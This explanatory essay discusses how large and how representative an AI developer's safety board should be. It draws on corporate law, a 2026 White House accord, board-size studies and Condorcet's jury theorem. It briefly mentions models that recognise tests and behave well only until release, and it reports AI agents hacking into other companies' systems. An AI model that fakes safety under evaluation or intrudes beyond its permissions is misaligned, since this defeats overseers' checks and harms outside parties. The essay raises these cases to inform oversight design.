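# How large and how representative should an AI developer's safety board be?

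## Safety boards at AI developers and the decisions they take

A safety board oversees safety decisions at a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). It can be the company's full board of directors, a committee of that board, a trust that picks directors, or a panel that only gives advice. Each has some say over whether a model (the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude) is safe enough to train further or release. The case for having such a board is that the developer collects the revenue from a release while much of the risk falls on other people. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they had no say in the release.

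People disagree about who should sit on these boards. Some want a few members who understand the technology, because a member who cannot read an evaluation (a test of what a model can do, or tends to do) has to take someone else's word for the result, usually a company employee's. Others want seats for those who bear the risk, such as workers, users and the public. They argue that how much danger a company may impose on strangers is not a technical question, and that engineers have no special standing to answer it. Both arguments seem sound, but they are mostly about different decisions. Much of the dispute becomes easier to handle once it is clear which decision a given board has to take and what power it has to enforce it.

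### Four kinds of body and what each can order

The board of directors has legal authority over the company. It can refuse a release, stop a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model) or dismiss a chief executive who will not stop one. Its weakness is that many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023). Directors therefore need an ally inside the company who does not answer to the executives.

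A board committee is a group of directors to whom the board delegates a task. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, one director is enough to form a committee, and the board can give it nearly all of its own authority. The exceptions include changing the bylaws and recommending a merger to the stockholders. A safety committee can therefore hold a veto over releases, as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does, or only the right to receive a quarterly presentation. The charter that creates the committee sets its powers, and the full board can usually rewrite that charter.

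The trustees of an appointing trust choose some of a company's directors, and they influence decisions about models, including releases, only through those directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. This power is large but slow to take effect, because new directors need time to learn what is going on. In April 2023, the idea of letting a company's ethics board appoint one or more directors was still unusual enough that Schuett and colleagues left it to their closing list of further questions.

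An advisory panel can only make recommendations. If its members are employees, they learn quickly what is happening inside the company, but senior management can disband the panel at any time, and members who argue against a launch risk their careers. Outsiders are more independent but know less about the company. A contract can make their decisions binding, and Schuett and colleagues knew of one ethics board with this power, Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. A company can still ignore a binding ruling, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. Most panels can only publicize their objections or resign. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without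 consulting them first.

### To whom directors owe their duties

A director has a duty of care (to inform herself before she decides) and a duty of loyalty (to put the organisation's interest ahead of her own). Whose interest counts depends on the legal form. In Delaware the position is roughly this:

| Legal form | What directors must serve | Who can take them to court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, on the company's behalf |
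| Public benefit corporation | A balance of three things: stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter | Over the balancing: stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares (in a listed company, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less) |
| Nonprofit | The organisation's stated purpose | Chiefly the state's attorney general |

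Directors of an ordinary company may still refuse a dangerous release. Courts seldom second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, and a board can nearly always defend caution as good for the company in the long run. But the directors are not obliged to weigh harm to strangers for its own sake.

One of their duties does come close to safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to his complaint, executives had received repeated positive tests for listeria, and the board's minutes showed no sign that the directors had been told. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way for the board to monitor the risks most central to the business,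 which for an ice cream maker means food safety. For a developer of frontier models (the most capable of their day), the same reasoning could cover the safety of its models. However, directors breach this duty only by acting in bad faith, and poor judgment alone is not enough. Australian law is worded more strictly. It requires directors to use the care of a reasonable person, and according to Mondaq's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, the Federal Court has applied that standard to the oversight of non-financial risks.

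The public benefit corporation is the most relevant legal form here, because Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls, both use it. Directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the people affected by the company's conduct, but those people cannot sue if the directors do this badly. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue, and they have the least reason to complain that a board favoured profit. Delaware law also protects any informed and disinterested decision about how to balance these interests, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The form therefore protects directors who choose caution but puts little pressure on them to do so.

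A nonprofit has no stockholders to satisfy, so its directors can put safety first if its stated purpose supports that. However, a foundation with a large stake in the company it controls still loses money when a launch is late.

These duties complicate the case for a representative board, because a worker or a member of the public who becomes a director takes on the same duties as every other director. She may share her group's knowledge and concerns with the board, but her vote has to serve the corporation or the nonprofit's purpose. On an advisory panel she could speak freely for her group, but her vote would usually not be binding.

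### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In the autumn of 2026 the choice of members became a practical problem at several companies at once. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), and does not imply a machine that outstrips people. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

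1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team with the power to check that those controls work and to see that the company fixes any faults.
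3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and makes sure that the company remedies what they find.

The promise is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Some who attended the White House meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

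The accord's only requirement for the committee's membership is that the committee be "independent". The clause appears nearly word for word in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Neither version defines independence, sets a minimum number of seats or requires any member to know anything about AI, so two retired bankers with no other tie to the company would qualify. Neither version explicitly gives the committee power to stop a release or a training run. The committee is to oversee, receive reports and ensure remedies, and a determined chair could interpret "ensure" as including a veto, but the wording does not require that reading. The only committee size Trump gave was for a separate body. Hindustan Times reports that he was considering a ten-member committee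 to oversee AI safety, but did not explain who would sit on it or how it would work.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, expects their boards to know enough about AI to set strategy and challenge management. According to Mondaq, the regulator is also concerned about directors who rely on material from AI vendors. These firms use AI but do not build frontier models, and it would be odd if their directors needed to know more about the technology than the directors of a company that does.

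According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed after a meeting with government officials on 3 December 2026 to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. Each company will aim to have its independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord. Boards therefore have a few weeks to find members, and the auditor may have had only a month to work before the committee first meets.

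### Five design questions

The paper by Schuett and colleagues is still the most useful starting point for what the accord leaves open. They define an "ethics board" as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, but their examples are advisory panels and Meta's Oversight Board. They treat the company's own board of directors as the body that such a panel tries to influence. They put five questions to a company that wants to set up an ethics board: what responsibilities it should have, what its legal structure should be, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether those should be binding, and what resources it needs.

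They write that most boards have between 10 and 20 members, and their rule of thumb is "more cases, more members". A larger board can take more cases, examine them in more detail and be more diverse. Discussion and agreement are easier on a smaller board, which also needs fewer people from a small pool of qualified candidates. However, a conflict of interest does more damage on a smaller board because each member makes up a larger share of it.

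The range of 10 to 20 members deserves caution because it is based on five boards as they stood in or before 2023: Meta's Oversight Board with 22 members, an internal Microsoft committee with 20, Google's short-lived 2019 advisory council with 8, and two successive Axon boards, the first with 11 and the second with 11 in the United States and 7 in Britain. Two of the five fall outside the range. More importantly, the figures only show what companies did, and two of these boards collapsed. Size apparently had little to do with either collapse. Google's council collapsed over who was on it, and one of Axon's boards collapsed over whether the company would consult it at all.

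The workload rule suits Meta's Oversight Board better than it suits an AI developer's safety board. The Oversight Board has a very large number of disputed posts to draw on and can split them among its members. A developer has far fewer major releases, and each may need the attention of the whole board, in which case adding a second dozen members would not halve each member's work.

Schuett and colleagues tell companies to consider expertise, diversity, seniority and public perception when choosing board members. They expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal knowledge. Executives are more likely to listen to senior members, which matters most when the board can only advise. A very controversial appointment can cause the whole board to fail. Schuett and colleagues also want historically marginalised communities to have adequate representation, partly because people with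 different lives are more likely to spot risks that nobody has seen before. This argument fails if the extra members spot nothing new, but the separate argument that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it does not depend on what they spot.

Board members could work full-time, 15 to 20 hours a week, or an hour or two as needed. Members of the outside boards in the paper all worked less than full-time. The earlier Axon board held two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between. Full-time members would understand the company far better, but people with the right expertise are scarce, and most of them already have jobs.

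According to the paper, most of these choices depend on context and no design suits every company, and it does not recommend one. That is a fair conclusion, but it gives little guidance to somebody who has to fill seats by January. In most cases, the missing context is what the board will have to decide.

### Four kinds of decision

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves several questions. It helps to sort a safety board's decisions into four kinds: judging facts, deciding how much risk to tolerate, checking management and acting in an emergency. These categories are a working tool for choosing members, not an established theory. They overlap, and no one has tested whether boards built around them do better.

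Questions of fact, such as whether safeguards work, favour expertise. Their answers don't depend on anybody's values, and the people most likely to get near the right answer are those who know which test is missing. Suppose a developer has built a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, and reports that testers failed to get past it in 2,000 attempts. That sounds like proof to a lay member, but a member with training in statistics knows that 2,000 independent attempts without a success are still consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of about 3 in 2,000. If people make 100,000 such attempts in a month, up to 150 could succeed. A member who has worked in security will add that the calculation assumes future attackers resemble the testers, whereas real attackers reuse and share whatever works. A member who knows evaluations will ask whether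 the testers had the version that the company means to ship, and whether the model could tell that it was being tested, since Schuett and colleagues warn that future systems may only pretend to be safe under testing.

Even when experts agree on the numbers, people may disagree about whether a company should release a model. Suppose, with invented figures, that the experts all believe a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 5,000 people, an average of half a death a year, and that the model will save 20 lives a year through better diagnosis. Somebody who adds up expected lives would release it. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is worse than the same number of scattered deaths may not. Nor may somebody who notices that the patients who gain and the people who might die are different people, and that the company consulted only its customers.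 Further testing will not settle this disagreement. Schuett and colleagues' list of things that make risk assessment hard includes both the question "What level of risk is acceptable?" and the observation that AI companies often have little contact with the people their systems affect most. An engineer's view of how much risk to put on other people has no more authority than a nurse's. If anyone has a special claim to be heard, it is the people who will bear the risk, which is a reason for a board that sets risk tolerance to be representative. It is harder to say who can speak for those people, and whether such members express what their group thinks.

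Checking management favours independent members. If executives write in a summary that the outside auditor found no serious problem, the board has to find out whether that is true. Schuett and colleagues describe how a company can mislead a board, on purpose or otherwise, by withholding information, overstressing good news, delivering papers late, or burying the important page in a long document. They think management's reports tend to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so a board needs several sources to check against each other. The listeria tests at Blue Bell are the classic case, if the complaint was right. No director needed a degree in microbiology to ask for the test results, but somebody had to ask, and keep asking when the answer was vague. A member whose salary, shares or next job depends on the chief executive has a reason to stop asking. Knowledge does not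 remove that reason, because the employee who understands the safeguards best may be the person least free to call the summary false. The White House Accord describes checking management more clearly than any other task of its board committees, which explains why "independent" is the only qualification in the clause, though it does not excuse the lack of others.

Finally, somebody may have to halt a training run the same night that monitoring software shows its AI agents have got into a computer outside the company. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed incidents in which agents hacked into other companies' systems. A board cannot help with this decision if it cannot convene in time. Under the rules that Schuett and colleagues quote from Meta's Oversight Board, members get at least eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person and two days' notice of a remote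 one, with an exception to the two days for imminent emergencies. A board that can meet only at the company's request is in a worse position, because the company may not request a meeting.

Suppose each member of a safety board has a 30% chance, independently of the others, of answering the phone within an hour. A board of fifteen that needs eight members present will manage it about 5% of the time, and a committee of three that needs two will manage it only about 22% of the time. If any one of the three may order a halt alone, the figure rises to about 66%, and a rota with one member always on call brings it close to certainty. A small committee therefore helps, but letting one member act alone helps more. This rule is easier to accept for halting a run than for restarting one, because a mistaken halt wastes some expensive computing time, while a mistaken restart could repeat the harm. The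 board can reasonably require a proper meeting before a restart. In most real emergencies, an engineer on duty will have stopped the run before any board member answers the phone. The board's role is to decide in advance that the engineer may do so without fear for her job, and that the chief executive may not quietly restart the run.

An actual release combines these kinds of decision, which causes trouble. The worst problem occurs when a judgment about how much risk to tolerate is presented as a fact. When an expert tells the board that the safeguards are "adequate", she has judged how well they work and, probably without noticing, how well they need to work. A board can guard against this by asking her for the failure rate and her uncertainty about it, then deciding for itself whether the safeguards are adequate.

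The four kinds of decision call for qualities that are hard to find in the same person. Many of the people who know most about testing frontier models work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one, so choosing members for their expertise can make a board less independent. A nurse or a union official who can speak for people outside the industry probably has a full-time job and may not be available at short notice. A developer might find one person with all four qualities, but it would be unwise to plan a board that needs seven.

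## How many seats: evidence from company boards

Economists have studied the size of company boards for decades, mostly by looking at profit and share value. A common claim is that a board works worse once it has more than about ten members. In *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, Lipton and Lorsch (1992) recommended at most ten members, and preferably eight or nine. Boards in a survey they cited averaged twelve at the time. Lipton, a corporate lawyer, and Lorsch, a Harvard Business School professor, based their limit on experience of boardrooms rather than data. If the limit also holds for safety boards, most of the 10-to-20-member range that Schuett and colleagues reported for ethics boards is too high.

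### Why a larger board might work worse

Lipton and Lorsch thought directors lacked time more than anything else. The typical board met fewer than eight times a year, its directors rarely spent a full working day together around a meeting, and in many boardrooms management's reports took up too much of that time. Lipton and Lorsch argued that with more than ten members, it becomes hard for everyone to speak in the time left, and directors come to believe that they are not supposed to speak freely. Many boardrooms already discouraged criticism of management. The chief executive, who knows the company best and usually sets the agenda, then leads the board by default.

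*Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* (Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells, 1998) describes a related argument by the economist Michael Jensen that directors on larger boards talk less candidly about how well the managers are doing, which gives the chief executive more control. This could explain why some companies keep boards that are too large. If slow discussion were the only problem, a company would notice and cut seats, but a chief executive who benefits from a weak board has little reason to propose it.

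Large boards may also encourage free riding, which *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) lists among the frictions of large groups. Suppose a safety board receives a 200-page evaluation report on a Friday and votes on Monday. Reading it properly takes up a member's weekend, while everyone benefits from any mistake she finds. With twenty members, each can assume that someone else will read the appendix, which may be harder to assume with only five.

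The cost of coordination is easy to put into numbers. A board of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may have a disagreement to settle or knowledge to exchange. The speaking times below assume a four-hour meeting, shared equally, in which management presents nothing:

| Members | Pairs | Minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 48 |
| 7 | 21 | 34 |
| 10 | 45 | 24 |
| 12 | 66 | 20 |
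| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 25 | 300 | just under 10 |

If presentations take half the meeting, each member of the board of 25 has less than five minutes to speak, which is about enough to ask one question and follow up on a vague answer.

These figures don't show that ten is the limit, because speaking time falls steadily as seats are added, with no sharp drop at the eleventh. A company can also make its board meetings longer or more frequent. Lipton and Lorsch wanted full-day meetings at least every two months, with a day's preparation for each, or more than 100 hours a year from every director. Fourteen members who meet for eight hours have the same 34 minutes each as seven who meet for four. The larger board has 91 pairs of members instead of 21, but most pairs never need to settle anything between them, and a good chair can keep the discussion from splitting into separate conversations.

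A larger board can be more diverse, but Lipton and Lorsch thought that five or six carefully chosen independent directors should provide all the breadth a board needs. They gave no evidence for that number, and they were writing about boards that oversee a company's long-term performance. Six seats are barely enough for a board that needs to understand model evaluations, computer security and the law, and is also supposed to hear from people outside the industry.

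### Correlations between board size and company results

The statistical work goes back at least to Yermack's *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (1996). He studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991, and measured their value by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Companies with larger boards had a lower Q, even after he controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider share ownership.

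In an earlier working paper with 792 companies, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, Yermack found that company value fell as boards grew from four to ten directors and then levelled off. A company with sixteen directors did about as well as one with eleven. On these figures, most of any harm that board size causes has already happened by about ten directors, the limit that people often cite Yermack to support. According to Eisenberg and colleagues, few companies in his published sample had fewer than six directors, and there was no consistent pattern below that size.

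Eisenberg and colleagues studied 879 much smaller companies in Finland, with median assets of about $800,000 and an average of 3.7 board members. They measured profit as return on assets relative to the industry median. Profit fell as boards grew from two members to six. The raw correlation was weak, at −0.17, so board size alone accounts for about 3% of the variation in this measure.

Their statistical models, which estimate profit and board size together, imply a much larger effect. The smallest of their six estimates implies that a typical firm that went from three board members to six would drop from just above its industry's median return on assets to about 14 percentage points below it. Three extra board members are unlikely to do that much harm to a small business. More likely, the estimates reflect some other difference between these firms.

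Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that small Finnish firms with larger boards may earn less because one of the board members is a banker. Banks finance many of these firms, and as a firm grows, an officer of the bank that lends to it may be one of the first people to join its board. The bank gets back only its loan with interest if a risky project succeeds, but may lose the loan if the project fails. The officer therefore has good reason to vote against risky projects, including some that would have made money on average. If this caution explains the lower earnings, it would be an argument for the extra seat on a safety board.

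Other researchers have looked for the same pattern elsewhere, with mixed results. Jenter and colleagues list studies that found a negative correlation in countries including Britain, Denmark, Switzerland, Malaysia and Singapore, no significant correlation in the Netherlands and South Korea, and a positive correlation among Australian companies and American banks. The choice of performance measure also matters. Eisenberg and colleagues report that Bhagat and Black reproduced Yermack's result with his measure but not with others.

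Part of the explanation may be that companies need different things from a board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008) found in *Boards* that complex companies (those that are large, diversified or heavily in debt), which need more advice, have larger boards with more outside directors. Across the whole sample, company value, measured by Tobin's Q, was lowest for mid-sized boards and higher for smaller and larger ones. Among complex companies, value rose with board size.

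The benefit that Coles and colleagues have in mind comes from advice. For example, a bank director who knows the Brazilian market helps the company expand into Brazil. A frontier AI developer is large, and its executives could probably use advice on many subjects, but a safety board exists mainly to check what management does. It is less clear that the board needs a fifteenth member for tasks such as asking an auditor about its findings.

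### Why correlations cannot settle the number

The more serious problem is that companies choose the size of their boards. An eighty-year-old steelmaker may have fourteen directors and low profits while a young software company has six directors and high profits, even if board size has no effect on profits. Researchers control for a company's age, size and industry, but they can't control for factors they don't observe, such as a founder who prefers a small board and is also good at business. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest interpreting the results of many board studies as the combined effect of how companies select directors and what those directors then do.

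Poor performance can also lead a company to enlarge its board. Suppose a company with eight directors makes large losses, and its lenders insist on adding three directors with experience of rescuing businesses. If the company is still doing badly the following year, the data will show a struggling company with eleven directors. In a simple correlation, this would look like evidence against large boards, even though the losses led to the larger board. Jenter and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies in financial distress do add directors.

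Eisenberg and colleagues tested whether poor results had led firms to enlarge their boards, using the 423 firms for which they could find records from two years earlier. Firms with poor results had replaced more of their directors, but their boards had not grown overall. That counts against reverse causation in small Finnish firms, but a third factor could still drive both profit and board size.

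### The German threshold at 10,000 employees

A better test needs companies that did not choose the size of their own boards, and Germany has some. Large German companies have two boards: a management board of executives, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees those executives. Since 1976 the law has set a minimum size for the supervisory board based on how many people the company employs in Germany: 12 members for 2,000 to 10,000 employees, 16 for up to 20,000, and 20 above that. Frankfurt School's *Corporate Governance in Germany* (2025) still lists these sizes.

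Jenter and colleagues compared companies just below 10,000 employees with companies just above. A company with 9,900 employees should be much like one with 10,100, except that the second must have at least 16 supervisors. If results drop suddenly at the threshold, the rule is a plausible cause. The researchers avoided the threshold at 2,000 employees because the share of seats reserved for workers also changes there. That share is one half on both sides of 10,000. Few companies were close enough to the 20,000 threshold to be useful for comparison.

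The main sample covers 67 companies with between 7,500 and 12,500 German employees, observed between 1987 and 2016. The median supervisory board had 12 members below the threshold and 16 above it. Return on assets (annual earnings before interest and tax, divided by total assets) dropped by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the sample included companies somewhat further from the threshold. For a company with €5 billion in assets, that is €115 million to €175 million a year. Among listed companies, Tobin's Q fell by 0.17 to 0.23, from an average of 1.35.

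They then tested other explanations for the result. If large companies generally earn less, profit should also drop at other sizes, so they repeated the analysis at eight made-up thresholds between 6,000 and 14,000 employees. None showed a significant drop, and the largest was 0.9 points. They also checked whether companies had stopped hiring at 9,900 people to avoid the larger board, but found no unusual cluster there. Companies just under the real threshold had not moved unusual numbers of jobs abroad either.

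A second test used the introduction of the law. It compared 38 listed companies that had more than 10,000 employees in 1975, shortly before the law passed, with 38 smaller ones. The median board grew from 13 to 20 seats in the larger companies and from 9 to 12 in the smaller ones. Return on assets fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points more in the companies with the larger increase in board size. The law required all these companies to give half their seats to workers, so the effect of that change should largely cancel out in the comparison.

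This is much better evidence than the correlations, because few of these companies can have chosen their board size for reasons connected with their profits. This also helps explain why Yermack saw no further decline beyond 10 directors, while the German companies did worse with 16 than with 12. An American company with 16 directors chose that number and may well have needed it. Many of the German companies apparently did not want 16, since most of those below the threshold stayed at exactly 12.

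The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Many companies below 10,000 employees had more than 12 supervisors anyway, so the average board grew only from 13.8 to 16.0 at the threshold. Jenter and colleagues also estimated the effect of having a large board, rather than just being subject to the rule, and found a fall of 4.9 to 6.2 points in their wider sample of companies. They advise caution about that figure because the sample is small. In small samples, an estimate also usually has to be large to be statistically significant, so the significant estimates tend to be too large.

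One of the researchers' checks also gives a weaker result. When they followed the same companies for three years on either side of crossing the threshold, return on assets fell by only 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the drop was not statistically significant. When they left out companies that had crossed recently, the gap grew to between 3.7 and 6.3 points. They conclude that a large board does lasting damage, which a short window around the change would miss. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if companies that have long been above the threshold differed in some way unrelated to their boards.

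More importantly for a safety board, the German evidence is about going from 12 members to 16 or more. Both sizes are above Lipton and Lorsch's limit, so the evidence doesn't show whether a board of seven would do better than one of ten.

### What the larger German boards did worse

The reason for the drop matters because only some explanations would carry over to safety. Jenter and colleagues found that profit margins fell by about 3 percentage points at the threshold while sales per euro of assets showed no consistent change, which suggests that companies with larger boards controlled their costs less well. Cost control has little to do with safety, and a board may even have to let costs rise to allow a longer round of testing.

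The evidence on takeovers is more relevant. A merger or acquisition typically needs the supervisory board's consent, so the board has to judge a large proposal that management has prepared and usually wants approved. A safety board does the same when an executive asks it to approve a release. Over the five trading days around an acquisition announcement, the share prices of companies just above the threshold did 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points worse than those of companies just below it. Investors apparently thought the larger boards were approving worse deals, though they were judging only what the deals were worth to them.

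There was no evidence that a chief executive can more easily control a large board. Companies above the threshold dismissed chief executives about as often as those below it, and were no less likely to do so after poor results. They also paid executives no more. These comparisons use an even smaller set of companies, so they could have missed a moderate effect. German executives also sit on a separate board, so they have fewer opportunities to dominate the supervisors. A chief executive is in a much stronger position when he chairs the board that is supposed to check him, as most did in the American companies that Lipton and Lorsch described.

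Another possible explanation is that the extra directors were worse. Those who joined after a company passed 10,000 employees seemed busier and less experienced, though the differences were not statistically significant. A company that needs four more supervisors has to appoint candidates it ranked lower. This problem could be worse for AI developers, which have so few independent experts to choose from. If a developer can find only five, a board of fifteen will contain those five and ten others. The ten may be worth having for other reasons, but they leave the experts with a third of the votes and speaking time.

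### Larger boards and steadier results

Average profit may not be the most useful measure of a board when the concern is safety. Cheng (2008), in *Board size and the variability of corporate performance*, found that companies with larger boards had less variable monthly share returns, return on assets and Tobin's Q. They also spent less on research and development, and less often made acquisitions or restructured.

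One plausible reason is that a larger group has to compromise more. More people must agree to a bold plan, and one of them will usually have a reason to weaken it. If so, a larger board prevents some disasters but also some triumphs, and the company's average profit could fall even as it becomes less likely to do something terrible. Many people would accept that trade for a company whose mistakes could hurt strangers.

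*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, by Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, supports this account. It reports that share returns vary more in companies whose chief executive holds more power, for instance as a founder or as the only insider on the board. Together, the two results are hard to reconcile with Jensen's argument that large boards hand control to the chief executive. If they did, companies with large boards should have more variable results, but Cheng found the opposite. Both findings are correlations, however, and stable old companies may simply add directors over time.

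Even if larger boards do cause steadier results, this is weaker support for a large safety board than it seems. A company's returns can be steady for fifteen years before an accident that kills people. Its share price also reflects harm to other people only to the extent that the company expects to pay for it. The steadiness in Cheng's data comes partly from companies doing less, which is cautious only when doing nothing is the safe option.

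At an AI developer, whether a large board's difficulty in reaching agreement is dangerous depends on the rule for releases. Suppose a board of eighteen cannot agree about a new model. If the company needs the board's approval, it cannot release the model. If the company may release unless the board objects, the model is released, and the larger board's difficulty in agreeing has made the outcome more dangerous. A developer that wants a large board should therefore require its approval for each release, while a board that can only object needs to be small enough to do so in time.

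### Profit as a stand-in for safety

All of these studies measure financial or business results, not accidents, product recalls or safety violations. In data like Yermack's, a board can even look better for making a worse safety decision. If a board delays a release by three months for more testing, the company earns less that year, whether or not the model was dangerous, than it would if the board had let a dangerous model through and nothing had happened.

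The evidence from company boards is still of some use. Too little speaking time and too many members who leave the reading to others would damage a discussion of biological weapons as surely as one about factory costs. The German results on takeovers are some evidence that large boards are worse at judging management's proposals, and there is no obvious reason why proposals to release a model should be an exception. But we can't use this evidence to estimate how much damage a large safety board would do, because a drop of 3 percentage points in return on assets can't be converted into a number of missed warnings.

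Counting accidents instead would address the question more directly, but it would take far more data. Suppose that one company in a hundred has a serious accident each year, and that smaller boards cut this to one in two hundred. The main German sample contains 454 company-years (one company observed for one year), so even at the higher rate it would include only four or five accidents, too few to tell a real difference from luck. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 4,700 company-years on each side of the threshold. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so their own records won't provide that much data.

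The company evidence is most useful as a warning against giving a safety board 16 or more seats instead of about 12. It gives little guidance on boards smaller than ten. Taken literally, the Finnish data imply that boards of two are best, but the managers of those firms probably owned them, so their boards had little conflict between owners and managers to police. A safety board has to stand up to executives who want to ship a product, and two people are easy to mislead and wear down.

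A developer could reasonably start with ten seats or fewer and ask what each further member would do that the existing ones cannot. Experience that nobody else on the board has, such as running security at a hospital, is a good reason to add someone. Making the board look more balanced is a weaker reason, unless the new member would represent people who have a claim to be heard. The developer can't determine who those people are from profit figures.

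## How many seats: when more members make a group more accurate

We can't tell from company records whether adding a member makes a board more likely to judge a danger correctly. The usual argument that it does dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet proved that, under certain conditions, a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter, and larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones. Whether a safety board has seven seats or nine matters less than how well it meets those conditions.

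### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a board votes on a question with two possible answers, only one of them right, such as whether a filter blocks at least 99.9% of requests for help with biological weapons. The board has an odd number of members, *n*, so there are no ties. Condorcet assumed that every member has the same probability, *p*, of being right, and that *p* is above one half. He also assumed that errors are independent, so that if one member is wrong, the others are no more likely to be wrong. The probability that the majority is right is then

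*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*. Take three members who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The same sum for other boards gives:

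| Members | Majority right if each member is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each member is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 21.3% |

As the last column shows, adding members makes a group less accurate if they lean towards the wrong answer, because a larger group is more likely to reach whichever answer its members lean towards. Sensible people can lean the wrong way. Suppose a model recognises tests and behaves well only until its release. Its test results look clean, so every member who trusts them votes to release it, and a board of fifteen such members is no safer than a board of five.

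When members are more likely to be right than wrong, a small group of skilled members can be more accurate than a larger, less skilled group. Five experts who are each right 75% of the time reach the right answer 89.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% for fifteen lay members who are each right 60% of the time. The lay group would need about 40 members to match the experts. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured how often board members judge a model's safeguards correctly, and the right answer may not be known for years.

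A company may also want to add lay members. If it adds ten to the five experts and everyone has one vote, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, less than one percentage point below the experts alone. But if the ten are only guessing, the figure falls to 75%, about the same as a single expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that adding a weaker member lowers the group's average ability but also makes it easier for the majority to outvote someone else's mistake. Which effect is larger depends on how much weaker the new member is.

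The theorem also treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but few people would consider delaying a safe model as bad as releasing a dangerous one. With a simple majority, the five experts would wrongly approve a dangerous model about 10% of the time. If a release needed four votes out of five, that rate would fall to 1.6%, but the experts would hold back a safe model 37% of the time.

### When members make the same mistakes

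Independence is the assumption a safety board is least likely to meet. Members who never speak to each other can still have correlated errors (mistakes they tend to make together), because they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. A secret ballot doesn't help with this. If all five experts read the same evaluation report and the report is wrong, they'll probably all be wrong.

Suppose that half the time the five experts all follow one shared source, such as the developer's summary of its tests, and that this source is right only 40% of the time. The rest of the time they judge independently, as before. The board is then right about 65% of the time (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 89.6%). Fifteen independent lay members would be right more often, 78.7% of the time.

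This example is a little unfair to the experts. The source is right less than half the time, so following it lowers each expert's accuracy from 75% to 57.5%, below that of a lay member. If the source were right 75% of the time, each expert would be as accurate as before, but the experts would make more of their mistakes together. Their board would then be right about 82% of the time, still more often than the lay members. The experts do worse than the lay members only if the source is right less than about 68% of the time. The lay members' advantage also depends on their being independent, which is doubtful if management briefs them too. If they followed the same bad summary half the time, they would be right as a group only 59% of the time.

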